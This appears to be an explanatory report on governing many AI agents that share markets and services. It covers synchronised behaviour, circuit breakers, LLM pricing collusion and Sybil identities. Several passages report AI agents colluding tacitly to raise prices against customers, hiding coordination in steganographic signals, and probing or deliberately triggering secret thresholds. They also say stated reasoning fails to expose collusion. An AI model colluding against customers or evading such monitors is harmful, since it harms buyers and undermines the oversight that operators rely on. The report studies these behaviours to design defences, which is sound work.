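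The second problem appeared in the simulated town, where penalties often failed to deter crime. In one of the earlier experiments there, a single agent whose profile included the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict" committed 90% of the crimes. Blocking harmful actions in advance worked on that agent, while penalties did not. In another experiment, penalised agents typically committed their next crime within an hour of simulated time.

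Finally, agents have to be willing to take part. The models that Wyse and colleagues tested accepted 86% of the contracts they negotiated. But on boards where one player could finish alone, coded contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68% without significantly changing the stronger player's. An agent working for a demanding principal might refuse such a contract or ask for something in return. When contracts could transfer points, the stronger player gained an average of 7.4 points with take-it-or-leave-it offers.

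The heaviest users of a shared API are in a similar position if they already get the service they want. The operator could serve only agents that have signed the contract, but it would need the power to exclude the others, just as it does to enforce a rate limit. Agents may also join willingly for reasons the operator dislikes, since a contract that punishes defectors can hold a cartel together.

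## Circuit breakers and delays against synchronised behaviour

Rate limits and contracts stop agents from breaking the rules, but agents can also cause damage with permitted actions if they all act at the same moment. For example, the 100 agents that sent 6,000 requests at once all stayed within their rate limits.

### A crowd that swings between two sellers

An invented example shows how synchronised switching can continue indefinitely. Of 1,000 buyer agents, 600 use seller A and 400 use seller B, and the busier seller always charges more. At each step, agents at the more expensive seller can switch. If they all do, B gets all 1,000 customers and becomes the more expensive seller. At the next step all 1,000 move to A, and they keep moving back and forth together. After the first switch, every agent always pays the higher price, even though each move was to the seller that was cheaper when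 the agent chose it.

If only one in ten of the agents at the more expensive seller switches at each step, A goes from 600 customers to 540 and then to 486. B is now busier, with 514, so agents start moving back. When the busier seller has x customers, it keeps 0.9x and the other then has 1,000 − 0.9x. The pattern repeats once x = 1,000 − 0.9x, which gives x = 1,000/1.9, or about 526. The two sellers then alternate between about 526 and 474 customers.

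| Share of agents at the dearer seller that switch | Steps until A is no longer busier | Final split |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1,000 and 0 |
| 50% | 1 | 667 and 333 |
| 10% | 2 | 526 and 474 |
| 1% | 19 | 503 and 497 |

Slower switching makes the swings smaller, but the crowd then takes longer to correct a real imbalance.

Even at 10%, the agents that switch choose badly, because they leave a seller with 526 customers and arrive at one that now has 526. A shrewder agent would stay. But if all 1,000 agents run on the same model and reach this same conclusion, nobody moves and the original imbalance remains. Game theorists call this a minority game, in which players choose between two sides and those on the less crowded side win. Any reasoning that all the players share defeats itself. According to the literature review in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), varied behaviour spreads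 a crowd better than individual sophistication does.

### Why agents act alike

Agents that never communicate can still move together because they share a model, a source of data or a rule. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) asked people and 16 language models open questions, such as naming a city. When rewarded for giving different answers, two copies of the same model still gave the same answer 27% of the time, compared with 4% for pairs of people. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made little difference.

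More agents do not average out an error they have in common. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, separate each trading agent's response to a wrong price from the rest of its behaviour. If that remainder has variance σ² for each of N agents and an average correlation of ρ between them, the variance of the group's average is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Only the first term shrinks as the group grows. In tests of seven models, the second term was about half of a single model's variance. At that level, ten agents reduce the variance to 55% of one agent's, and 1,000 agents reduce it only to 50%. More capable models were more strongly correlated with each other.

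Agents that act alike can help a market as well as harm it. In Ross and colleagues' simulated market, adding language-model traders brought the price closer to its true value when their information was accurate. The researchers then gave every trader commentary saying the value signal was 25–30% too high. With only language models trading, the pricing error rose to five to seven times what it was with random traders.

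Evidence on whether agents copy one another is mixed. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) cites Federal Reserve experiments in which language-model agents herded less than people and relied mostly on their own information. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reports that agents told to maximise profit begin to follow the crowd when doing so is profitable, though they pass up most opportunities to profit this way. But agents that share a model can converge on one choice without seeing what the others do.

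### Freight shippers that choose the same carrier

*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes a simulated freight market. Each day for 30 days, 50 language-model agents ranked their top three of 20 carriers for a load. Carriers had limited capacity and raised their prices when demand exceeded it. On the first day, before the agents had any history to copy, the most popular carrier received 14 to 37 of the 50 first choices, depending on the run.

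Full trucks and rising prices then pushed agents to other carriers. The three most popular carriers' share of first choices fell from 79% to 42%, compared with 18% for random choice. In the process, the average price shippers paid rose from 0.53 to 0.96 per unit of freight.

The remedy that worked was to show each carrier's remaining capacity and update it during the day. This lowered the top three carriers' final share from 46% to 29% and raised the shippers' average gain per unit from 0.19 to 0.41. Total gains, including the carriers', rose by less, from 0.63 to 0.76, which suggests that part of the shippers' benefit came out of carriers' profits. A carrier might therefore understate its spare capacity to keep prices up. The figures also need to be current, because if all 50 agents saw the same old figure, they could rush to the same empty carrier, like the buyers in the switching example.

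Neither randomising the order of the list nor dividing the shippers among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made a clear difference. However, all 50 agents used the same prompt template, so independently built agents would probably converge less.

### Five ways to break up a crowd

An operator can stop agents from all acting on the same goal at once, even if it can't stop them from having that goal. The table gives one way to set up each remedy.

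| Remedy | What the operator measures | Trigger | Reset | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random timing | Nothing | Any signal that many agents receive | Each wait ends by itself | Slower reactions |
| Mandatory delay | Time since an agent's last action | Every action, or only large ones | A timer | Agents can't react quickly to real changes |
| Batch processing | Total demand in each interval | The end of the interval | Automatic, with each new batch | Everyone waits, and one operator must handle all the orders |
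| Varied models | How similar the agents' choices are | One model exceeds a set share of agents | The operator, when the share falls | Some principals can't use the model they prefer |
| Tiered breaker | Load, price or total activity | A series of thresholds | A timer for mild steps, a person for a full halt | Useful activity stops too |

Random timing is the simplest way to keep agents from acting at once, but language models are poor at it. *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) had 11 agents play the minority game, in which each player picks one of two sides and those on the less crowded side win. Some agents used Gemini 3.1 Pro and the others used the smaller Flash-Lite. A win was worth 1 point and a loss −1. When six agents used Pro, they scored an average of 0.33 points a round less than the five using Flash-Lite, though this result comes from only two runs. The researchers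 then gave every agent a private random number. The obvious rule was to choose one side if the number was below one half and the other if it was above, but only 58% of the Pro agents' choices matched it, when chance alone would give 50%. It would be safer to have ordinary software draw the number and impose the delay.

Agents that act at random can overload a shared resource less often than agents that learn. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), seven agents built on very small models competed for a limited resource. When there was room for only one, agents that learned and formed groups overloaded it 91.5% of the time. If each had instead tried with a probability of one in seven, the overload rate would have been about 26%. However, choosing that probability requires knowing the capacity, which Johnson's agents did not know.

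As with retry delays, a selfish agent gains by skipping the wait. The operator can prevent this by holding each request for a random time after it arrives.

A mandatory delay has to be staggered. If every buyer in the switching example had to wait ten steps between moves, they would all be free to move at the same time, so the crowd would swing less often but just as far. If the operator instead divided the buyers into ten groups of 100 and let one group move at each step, no more than 100 could move together.

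Batch processing lets the operator see all the requests made in an interval before granting any. When 600 buyers ask to leave A, the operator can pick 100 of them at random to move, so that each seller has 500. Being first within the interval brings no advantage, so agents have no reason to race. But an agent that submits requests under several names improves its chance of being picked, so batching is open to the same Sybil attacks as quotas.

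### Varying the rules instead of the models

The evidence that using a wider range of models reduces synchronised behaviour is weak. Ross and colleagues found that two models from the same company were not significantly more correlated than two from different companies. In Johnson's experiment, combining varied models with learning reduced overload when the resource had room for more than about half the agents, but increased it when there was less room.

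*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) compares remedies in a simulated stock market where agents manage clients' savings. The agents hold 5% of the market and follow programmed rules, such as selling when prices become volatile. The table shows how each remedy changed the severe market falls the agents caused, measured as the five-day fall exceeded in only 1% of periods.

| Remedy | Change in severe falls | Days on which the breaker was active |
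|---|---|---|
| Ten equally popular model providers | 0% | – |
| Spreading each trade over five days | −24% | – |
| Giving agents different selling thresholds | −52% | – |
| Breaker, looser setting | −35% | 14.6% |
| Breaker, tight setting | −59% | 54.4% |
| Five-day trades, different thresholds and the looser breaker | −63% | 0.7% |

The breaker capped the agents' total trading once it passed 20% of the market's daily volume in the looser setting, or 10% in the tight one. Used alone, the tight breaker interfered on more than half of all days. With the other two remedies in place, the looser breaker was almost never needed. None of these remedies had a measurable cost to clients on average.

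More providers didn't help because differing opinions mostly moved money from one share to another, while the selling rules made everyone leave the market together. Variety did help when one provider failed. False information fed to a provider serving 80% of agents lowered the market by up to 1.05%, compared with 0.19% when it served 10%.

Kohli's agents never tried to get ahead of one another. In a real market, an agent that sells everything at once gets a better price than agents that spread their sales over five days, and a client whose threshold is reached late sells after the others have pushed the price down. Each principal would therefore prefer the other agents to be the slow ones, so an operator or regulator would probably have to impose the differences in thresholds and selling speeds.

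### Slowing, throttling and halting

A circuit breaker is an automatic rule that slows or stops activity when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. A tiered breaker has several thresholds and applies a stronger measure at each one. On a server that can handle 100 requests a second, the operator might add a short random delay to new tasks at a load of 80, halve every agent's rate limit at 90, and refuse new tasks at 98 while finishing those already under way.

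Each step needs to switch off at a lower load than it switches on. If throttling began and ended at 90, the load would drop to 89, throttling would stop, and the load would climb back and trigger it again. The operator could instead keep throttling on until the load had stayed below 75 for a minute.

After a halt, the operator can readmit agents in random order, a tenth at a time, so that waiting requests don't all arrive at once. A person should decide when to end a full halt, since the original cause may still be there, but people can't approve every small adjustment. Reid and colleagues list oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures to expect, which is a reason to let the milder steps reset automatically.

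### The flash crash of 2010

Stock markets have the longest record of using circuit breakers and delays. On 6 May 2010, a firm used an algorithm to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, in around 20 minutes. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the Dow Jones index fell 1,000 points within minutes that day. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the algorithm sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. This created a feedback loop, because if alarmed traders doubled the volume, the algorithm sold twice as fast.

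At 2:45:28 p.m. the futures exchange's own circuit breaker paused trading for five seconds. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders but not complete them (IFM, 2011), so it worked rather like a single batch. Prices then recovered. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credits the pause with giving traders time to supply new orders. That is plausible, but the company was judging its own safeguard, and we can't tell from a single crash what would have happened without the pause.

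The separate breakers for the whole stock market, in place since 1988, did not trip. Their thresholds were falls of 10%, 20% and 30%. Regulators later lowered these to 7%, 13% and 20% and shortened the temporary halts to 15 minutes, as WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules* reports. Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) reports that the first two levels can each halt trading once a day, and only before 3:25 p.m., while the third closes the market for the rest of the day.

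The US market regulator, the SEC, also approved five-minute pauses for individual shares in June 2010. In May 2012 it approved Limit Up-Limit Down, which blocks trades too far from a share's average price over the previous five minutes. This can stop a bad trade before it happens, whereas a market-wide breaker acts only after a large fall.

### China's four-day breaker

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016. A 5% move in the CSI 300 share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move stopped it for the day (BOFIT, 2016). The breaker closed the market on 4 January and again on 7 January. The second time, the market closed less than half an hour after opening, and investors could trade for less than 15 minutes of that because of the first halt. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening, with Shanghai shares down 12% since the end of December.

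Many observers blamed a "magnet effect", in which traders who see a halt approaching rush to sell before it traps them, and so bring it on. Researchers disagree about whether this happened. The two thresholds were also only two percentage points apart, compared with six for the first two US levels, so a small further fall after the first halt closed the market. The regulator's spokesman, quoted by Fortune (2016), said the breaker was not the main cause of the slump but that its "negative effect" outweighed the positive. Kim, Suardi and Zhao found in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* that the halts delayed the market in finding the right price and contributed to volatility.

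Software agents could rush to act before a halt faster than people would, since they can read a published threshold and calculate how close it is. This matters most when a halt traps agents that act too late in a position that loses money, such as holding falling shares, and less when they lose only time waiting for an API.

### Secret or published thresholds

Keeping the threshold secret makes it harder for agents to rush to act before a halt, stay just below the limit, or trigger a halt on purpose, which an agent might do to block a rival. But the threshold may not stay secret if agents can experiment. An agent that can safely test a fixed threshold between 0 and 100 can find it to within one unit in seven tries by halving the remaining range each time. Agents that share their results need fewer tests each.

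Secrecy also disadvantages honest participants, who can't plan to stay within a limit they don't know and can't easily show that the operator halted them by mistake. An operator with agents of its own could halt its competitors and claim that they had exceeded the limit.

As a compromise, the operator could publish the rule and a range, then draw the exact threshold at random each day. With a known threshold of 5%, an agent that sees the market down 4.8% knows that a further fall of 0.2 points will stop trading. If the threshold could be anywhere from 5% to 7%, a 0.2-point fall from 5% would have only a one in ten chance of stopping trading. Some agents would still leave early, but they would have less reason to leave at the same moment. The operator could give each day's threshold to an auditor beforehand and publish it afterwards, so that participants could check and contest a halt. The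 US and Chinese breakers both used published thresholds, so their record can't show whether a random threshold would work better.

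## Collusion: when cooperation between agents does the harm

Most of the remedies described so far are meant to get agents to cooperate. But when the agents are sellers, cooperating can mean keeping prices high at their customers' expense. Buyers can also cooperate to keep prices low at a seller's expense, as the agents in the earlier bidding game did when they cut their bids together.

### How two sellers keep a price high without talking

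Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs each of them $10 to supply. Every day 100 customers buy from the cheaper seller, or split evenly if the prices are equal. Customers will pay up to $20, and prices are in whole dollars. If both sellers charge $20, each sells 50 units and makes a $500 profit a day.

Seller B could cut its price to $19, take all 100 customers and earn $900. But if seller A matches the cut the next day, each then sells 50 units at $19 and earns $450. B has gained $400 once and now earns $50 a day less than it did at the old price, so eight days later the gain is gone. If B expects A to match and cares about more than the next week or so, it does better to stay at $20. Neither seller has sent a message, since each only needs to see the other's price.

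Software strengthens this effect because it reacts faster. If A matches within an hour, B gains only about $17 and loses it in eight hours. *Pricing with algorithms* (Lamba and Zhuk, 2022) analyses two sellers that each choose an algorithm for responding quickly to the other's price. With only two possible prices and standard assumptions about profit, the sellers always end up at the monopoly price, the one a single seller would choose.

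Matching can also push a low price up. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired an agent running on Gemini 3 Flash with a seller that followed a simple rule, raising its price one step after a sale and lowering it one step after no sale. From the third round, the agent matched the other seller's price exactly. The two then split the customers, which counted as a sale under the rule, so the rule-based seller raised its price and the agent followed. By round 21 both had reached the highest price allowed. This was a single run, but prices rose without any agreement and with only one seller capable of planning.

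### Explicit, tacit and hidden collusion

In explicit collusion, sellers agree on what to do, perhaps in messages between their agents. Those messages are the evidence, if somebody keeps them.

Tacit collusion, as in the $20 example, involves no agreement, so the evidence is in the prices. They stay well above cost, and when one seller cuts its price, the others respond quickly, and then prices often climb back. Similar prices alone prove little, because sellers whose costs rise together can also charge similar prices. Lee (2026) notes in *Who Leads and Who Collects* that antitrust law generally requires an agreement, so it is unclear whether the law covers programs that reach high prices without one.

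In hidden collusion, agents conceal their signals. They can hide information in harmless-looking messages, which is called steganography. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) point out in *Institutional AI* that the prices, quantities and timing of agents' offers can also carry signals. Each message may look innocent by itself, so an investigator has to look for an unexplained link between what one agent sends and what another then does. The experiments below mostly concern tacit collusion, because the researchers gave the agents no way to talk.

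### From learning algorithms to language models

The early evidence came from Q-learning, in which a program tries different actions and updates an estimate of the reward from each. In 2020 Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello simulated two Q-learning sellers with similar products. As Lee recounts, the programs learned to charge more than the competitive price, punished price cuts and then returned to the high price. Other researchers argued that some results of this kind arise because the programs have explored too little to discover that a lower price would earn more.

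*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) says that Q-learning sellers also need long training and that rivals may be able to exploit them. Language models don't need that training. In 2024 Fish and colleagues put GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market for 300 rounds. They told the agents to maximise long-run profit and gave them a record of recent rounds and their own notes. Prices soon rose above the competitive level, although seemingly innocuous changes to the prompt affected how far they rose. The agents often mentioned avoiding a price war in their notes.

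Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) studied German petrol stations. Where two stations competed locally, their margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. This suggests that the harm depends on how the programs interact. However, the study covered older pricing software, not language models.

### Markets run by recent models

Lee ran markets of four sellers using the cheapest models from four companies, with 20 runs of 200 rounds for each combination. Each unit cost 1 to supply. At the competitive price of 1.33, no seller could gain by changing its price alone. The monopoly price was 2.05. Lee showed the agents prices from the last 20 rounds and told them to maximise long-run profit.

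In the table, a profit of 0 is the competitive level and a profit of 1 is the monopoly level. Customers' benefit is 0 at the monopoly price and 1 at the competitive price.

| Sellers | Average price | Sellers' profit | Customers' benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | −0.19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | −0.11 |
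| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 0.94 |

Low profits can also result from prices that are too high. The GPT sellers earned little mainly because their prices drifted so high that customers stopped buying. Gemini always opened at 3.00, and in four of the 20 all-Gemini runs the price stayed there, which left each seller with less than half its competitive profit. The agents described this as stable cooperation. A well-run cartel would have charged less, which would have been better for both customers and sellers.

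The seller that keeps the price up may not be the one that profits most. When two Gemini sellers competed with two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek charged 1.79, but DeepSeek earned more. Lee points out that a regulator looking for the biggest winner would find a follower rather than the seller that led the price up, which gained relatively little.

Outcomes also depend on what the agents see. Bichler and colleagues tested agents in a market like the $20 example, where the cheapest seller gets every customer. When both agents saw all recent prices and set a new one each round, customers kept 15% of the gains from trade. When agents running on the same model saw only summaries of their own results and revised their prices every 25 or 50 rounds, customers kept 95%. A regulator that tested only the model would miss this difference.

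### How far the results depend on simple markets

Sceptics argue that these experiments make collusion too easy by using identical agents in simple markets. Keppo, Li and colleagues tested this in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) by making the sellers differ. The table shows how far average prices ended above or below the competitive level. Each DeepSeek figure comes from ten runs and each GPT figure from five.

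| Two sellers | DeepSeek-R1 (32 billion parameters) | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both plan ahead and see each other's prices | +22% | +57% |
| One cares only about immediate profit | +10% | +36% |
| One can't see the other's past prices | +7% | +42% |

Adding sellers also eventually reduced the price increase. With DeepSeek agents that planned ahead, it was 36% with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. Pairing a language model with a Q-learning program kept prices within 8% of the competitive level. Ordinary learning algorithms often reach competitive prices without a language model present. In Bichler and colleagues' market, 25 of 28 pairings of such algorithms ended near the competitive price, though some took millions of rounds.

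These results are a good reason not to predict real price increases from a laboratory market, which leaves out stock levels, customers' searches and sellers with many products. They are weaker evidence that ordinary variety among sellers will protect customers. With GPT-5-mini, even mismatched sellers raised prices by more than the identical DeepSeek agents did. Pairing a large DeepSeek model with a smaller one left the increase at 21%. Lee found no significant difference overall between markets with mixed models and markets with a single model, although the market with one agent of each model was clearly more competitive. In the study by Keppo and colleagues, the differences that mattered most were in the sellers' goals, information and type of algorithm. Shops that buy similar pricing tools may differ little in any of these.

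### Written bans and enforced rules

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared a written ban on collusion with an enforced one in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and a larger total lowers the price. There were two firms and two products, and each firm could make one product for 40 and the other for 50. The price of a product was 100 minus half the total output.

If the firms compete, each makes both products, sells them at about 63 and earns about 1,444 a round. If they divide the market, so that each makes only the product that costs it less to produce, each can sell 60 units at a price of 70 and earn 1,800 a round, about 356 more.

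The researchers ran 90 simulations under each of three sets of rules, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash alone and in pairs. Under the written ban, the prompt told the firms not to collude. Under enforcement, software checked the published quantities for signs of collusion and issued warnings, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and finally suspensions. Each firm could see its status and how to regain good standing.

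| Rules | Severe collusion | Strong or severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 71.1% |
| Written ban | 44.4% | 68.9% |
| Enforced penalties | 5.6% | 24.4% |

As with contracts, a fine has to be large enough to make up for the cases that go undetected. If the software catches half of all cases, a 35% fine on 1,800 is 630, or 315 on average, which is less than the 356 gained. A 75% fine costs 675 on average and would be enough. In practice the software issued 427 fines and only 12 suspensions.

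The improvement is large, but the study's scale measures how the firms divide production, not what customers pay, and the fines targeted that division too. In the earlier study whose game the researchers reused, firms often made about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. If each firm does this with its cheaper product, the price is 57.50, lower than under ordinary competition, yet it scores as severe collusion on the study's scale. The penalties may therefore have prevented some behavior that was harmless to customers. The researchers also warn that firms could learn to stay just inside fixed thresholds.

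Evidence conflicts on whether written bans prevent collusion. GPT-5 Mini's average collusion score rose from 2.93 to 3.60 out of 4 when its prompt banned collusion. But when Keppo and colleagues told two GPT-5 Mini sellers to avoid collusion, prices fell almost to cost, 29% below the competitive level. The games and the wording differed, so the same model may respond to a ban in one market and not in another. Unenforced warnings also often failed in Huang and colleagues' experiments, and simulated sellers could drift into high prices without a channel for coordinating. A company that profits from high prices also has little reason to put a ban in its agent's prompt, and outsiders can't easily check whether it has.

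### The same tools protect a lake and a cartel

Repeated dealings, visible records and messages help agents enforce limits on the use of a shared resource. Agents in GovSim overused their resource more when they couldn't talk. In a simulation by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, the agents that drained the energy reserve could neither communicate nor see one another's withdrawals. But the same conditions also help sellers in a cartel punish a member that defects by cutting its price.

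Even a single act of restraint can serve either purpose. In the GovSim lake, five agents that agree to catch 50 tons a month in total leave enough fish to refill it. If they sold their fish and agreed to catch only 30 tons, the lake would still refill to the same 100 tons, so the extra restraint would only make fish scarcer for customers. To allow the 50-ton agreement but forbid the 30-ton one, an operator has to know how much the lake can yield.

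### What an operator can limit, measure and watch

An operator can give agents the information they need to protect a shared resource while withholding information that would help them keep prices high. It could tell every agent how much of the resource is left and what rate of use is sustainable, but send each agent's individual use only to a monitor and keep rivals' bids private. In Bichler and colleagues' market for differing products, hiding rivals' prices roughly halved the amount by which prices exceeded the competitive level, as did replacing detailed histories with summaries, though individual runs varied widely.

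Hiding rivals' prices from agents can also fail to prevent high prices. In one run, an agent that couldn't see its rival's prices learned from its own sales that customers still bought at high prices. The market price averaged 0.26, when the product cost 0.10 and the ceiling was 0.36. Open shops have to show prices to customers, so rivals' agents can read them too. Restricting access is more practical for sealed bids and private data. The US Department of Justice's settlement with RealPage, which Keppo and colleagues discuss, targeted the use of competitors' non-public data in pricing algorithms.

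Operators also need to measure outsiders' share of the benefit separately. In the $20 example, raising both prices from $11 to $20 moves $900 a day from customers to sellers. The same 100 sales take place, so the total benefit to everyone is unchanged, and operators would not see the problem in welfare efficiency even if it included the customers.

Reading the agents' reasoning is not enough to catch collusion. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) compared nine models' stated reasoning with their pricing. With three sellers, GPT-5's reasoning matched its behaviour best, but it still kept prices above the competitive level. Bichler and colleagues recommend following the prices of individual sales over time, because an average doesn't show whether the price stayed high or sellers repeatedly undercut each other.

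A platform can also make price cuts profitable by sending customers to cheaper sellers. Keppo and colleagues credit this approach to earlier work by Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest. Suppose seller B in the $20 example cuts its price to $19, and the platform sends B all 100 customers for five days, even after A matches the cut. B would gain $2,000 instead of $400, and it would take 40 days of lower profits to cancel that gain instead of eight. But a platform that takes a percentage of every sale earns more when prices are high, so it may not want to do this.

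## Identity, monitoring and who can enforce the rules

A platform that rewards price cuts has to know which sellers are really separate companies, see all their prices and control where customers go. Most of the other remedies similarly need someone who can tell the agents apart, see their total use and impose a consequence. An operator can't hold a principal to a quota if it can't link that principal's accounts, and an auditor who finds a breach won't deter further breaches without the power to suspend anyone.

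### Three settings for the shared API

Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three settings by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. The table shows, for each setting, who could use each remedy at the shared API.

| Remedy | One organisation governs all | Organisations share rules | Nobody governs the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limits | The organisation, for each agent | The operator, for each member | The API's owner, for each account, but a principal can open several |
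| Prices | The organisation, through internal budgets | The operator, by billing members | The API's owner, from anyone who can pay |
| Norms | The organisation, by instructing its agents | The members, who can suspend an offender | Volunteers, who can't expel anyone |
| Contracts | Hardly needed | The members, with an agreed arbitrator | Any two parties, if software or escrow enforces the deal |
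| Circuit breakers | The organisation, which can stop the agents themselves | The operator, for the shared service | Each owner, for its own service only |

In the open setting, the API's owner still controls its own server but no longer has any power over the agents' principals or the other services those agents use.

A company that governs every agent in its system can lose that control without noticing. This happens when it builds a customer-service agent for people and a customer sends an agent instead. The company could offer agents a separate entrance, but an agent that doesn't identify itself can still use the one for humans. The safest response is to limit what the company's own agent can do, though this also makes it less useful.

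### Why cheap identities are hard to rule out

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) argued that without a trusted authority, large networks can't stop one party from posing as many. A server can learn about strangers from such an authority, from its own tests, or from other strangers, and Douceur showed that the last two are not enough under realistic conditions.

A server might test newcomers with a puzzle that takes a lot of computing power to solve and almost none to check. It sends each newcomer a random number. The newcomer must find digits to put before and after it so that a scrambling function, called a hash, gives a result ending in a certain number of zeros. Trial and error is the only method, and in binary each extra zero doubles the work. But a party with 50 times the computing power of the weakest honest user can solve 50 puzzles in the time allowed and get 50 identities. The server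 also has to test everyone at once. Otherwise one computer can pass the test repeatedly under different names.

Vouching has a similar weakness. Suppose a newcomer gets in if five existing members vouch for it. An attacker that already has five identities can use them to admit any number of others. Even an attacker that can pass only one test at a time can exploit members who test at different times. If there are 100 honest members, it can approach them in 20 groups of five, using a different name for each group, and end up with 20 identities, each vouched for by five honest members.

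Some systems rely on an authority implicitly. A service that allows one account per internet address depends on the bodies that hand out addresses, and Douceur warned that an unrelated change in how addresses work could remove the protection. His argument is that false identities can't be prevented entirely, which still leaves room for making them hard to create.

Reid and colleagues report that security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to only about 17,000 people, or roughly 88 agents per person. Running many agents is not an attack in itself, but it makes a vote or popularity score on such a network a poor measure of how many people agree.

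### Poisoned reputations

False identities can also praise one another. If one party controls agents A, B, C and D, then A, B and C can report successful dealings with D until D looks like a popular and reliable supplier. Genuine complaints get lost among the false praise. A language model that summarises the feedback may make this worse, since Reid and colleagues report that such models tend to give praise more weight than criticism. *AgentValve* points out that if clients pay larger sums to providers with better reputations, there is no limit to what a provider with a false reputation could take from them.

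One defence is to count only evidence that leads back to someone the client already trusts. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) calculates ratings from agents' payment histories in this way. One of its three methods uses maximum flow, the most that can pass through a network when each link has a limited capacity. If links with a total capacity of $50 connect a client's trusted contacts to a ring of false accounts, no more than $50 of trust can reach the ring, even if its accounts pay one another millions.

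Ramji and colleagues tested their methods with simulated attackers and data on 66 million payments, averaging about nine cents each. Manipulating the ratings of 813 buyers cost attackers 20% of those buyers' total spending, and was about 23 times harder than under a standard rule based on similar buyers' choices. A cost proportional to spending may not deter an attacker who can steal more than that. Honest newcomers also have few links to anyone, so such a system tends to favour established providers.

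### Making extra identities expensive

The most direct defense against Sybil attacks is to verify each principal and give it a single root credential, to which all its agents must link. An operator can then set one quota per principal, however many agents that principal runs. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, verification in practice takes a manual or in-person check, which can be costly and slow, and the authority must also find and cancel lost or stolen identities. Phone numbers and bank cards are cheaper to check, but one person can have several.

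Verification can also expose people's private lives. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) gives the example of someone who asks their agent to find a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. A record of visits to airline websites would reveal much less than those instructions. If every service sees the same identifier, someone could combine the records that different services hold on a person's agents.

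A service often doesn't need to know who the person behind an agent is. Flanagan distinguishes an agent's identity from its authority, since a service can check that an agent has permission to do something without learning who granted it. An issuer could also give each person a different pseudonym for every service. The API's owner could then enforce one quota per person, but it couldn't match its records with an airline's. The drawback is that one service couldn't recognize a person another had banned.

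An operator can charge deposits and registration fees without knowing anyone's name. At 5% interest, a $100 deposit per account costs an honest user $5 a year in lost interest. A principal with 100 accounts ties up $10,000 and loses $500 a year, which it may accept if each extra quota is worth more than $5 a year. The deposit deters such a principal only if the operator can detect the false accounts and keep the money, so the operator still has to identify them.

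A fee for each account deters an attacker from opening more if it exceeds what an extra quota is worth to them. But it also excludes honest users who value access at less than the fee. Heavy users usually value capacity most, so a fee high enough to stop them from splitting their usage across accounts will probably drive out small users first. Charging for each request avoids this, because splitting then saves nothing.

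### Standards and payment credentials

In February 2026 the US standards agency NIST published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, by Booth, Fisher and colleagues. NIST plans to adapt existing tools such as OAuth, a protocol that lets a user grant software limited access. Logs should make it possible to trace an action to an agent, and from there to the person who delegated the authority, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. The paper drew more than 600 responses, but the project to demonstrate these methods was still only planned in November, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026).

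In *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, Flanagan (2026) found that many other bodies are working on parts of the problem, with less duplication than one might expect. It is still unsettled whether an identifier should refer to a piece of software or to a single running copy of it. An API's owner needs to know which copy sent a request and whether a sub-agent shares its parent's quota. Credentials can also remain valid after what they certify is no longer true. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lists several threats, including an agent that switches to a different model while running and an owner who disowns the agent after it causes harm.

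Agent identification still needs an issuer that everyone trusts. Reid and colleagues compare this with website encryption, which became nearly universal after Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates automatically. Nobody issues certificates for agents this way. Even US government agencies have no unified system for identifying agents, an official said in PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

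Identifying agents is further along in payments, perhaps because banks already check their customers' identities. Mastercard's Agent Pay launched in Australia in January 2026, and Visa and Stripe introduced similar systems around the same time. With Agent Pay, the shop, its bank and the card issuer can each see that an agent made the purchase. The FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry group, began work in April on common standards for agents' logins and payments. But a payment credential doesn't help when there is no payment, so one person can still send free requests through a hundred agents.

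### What only a population monitor can see

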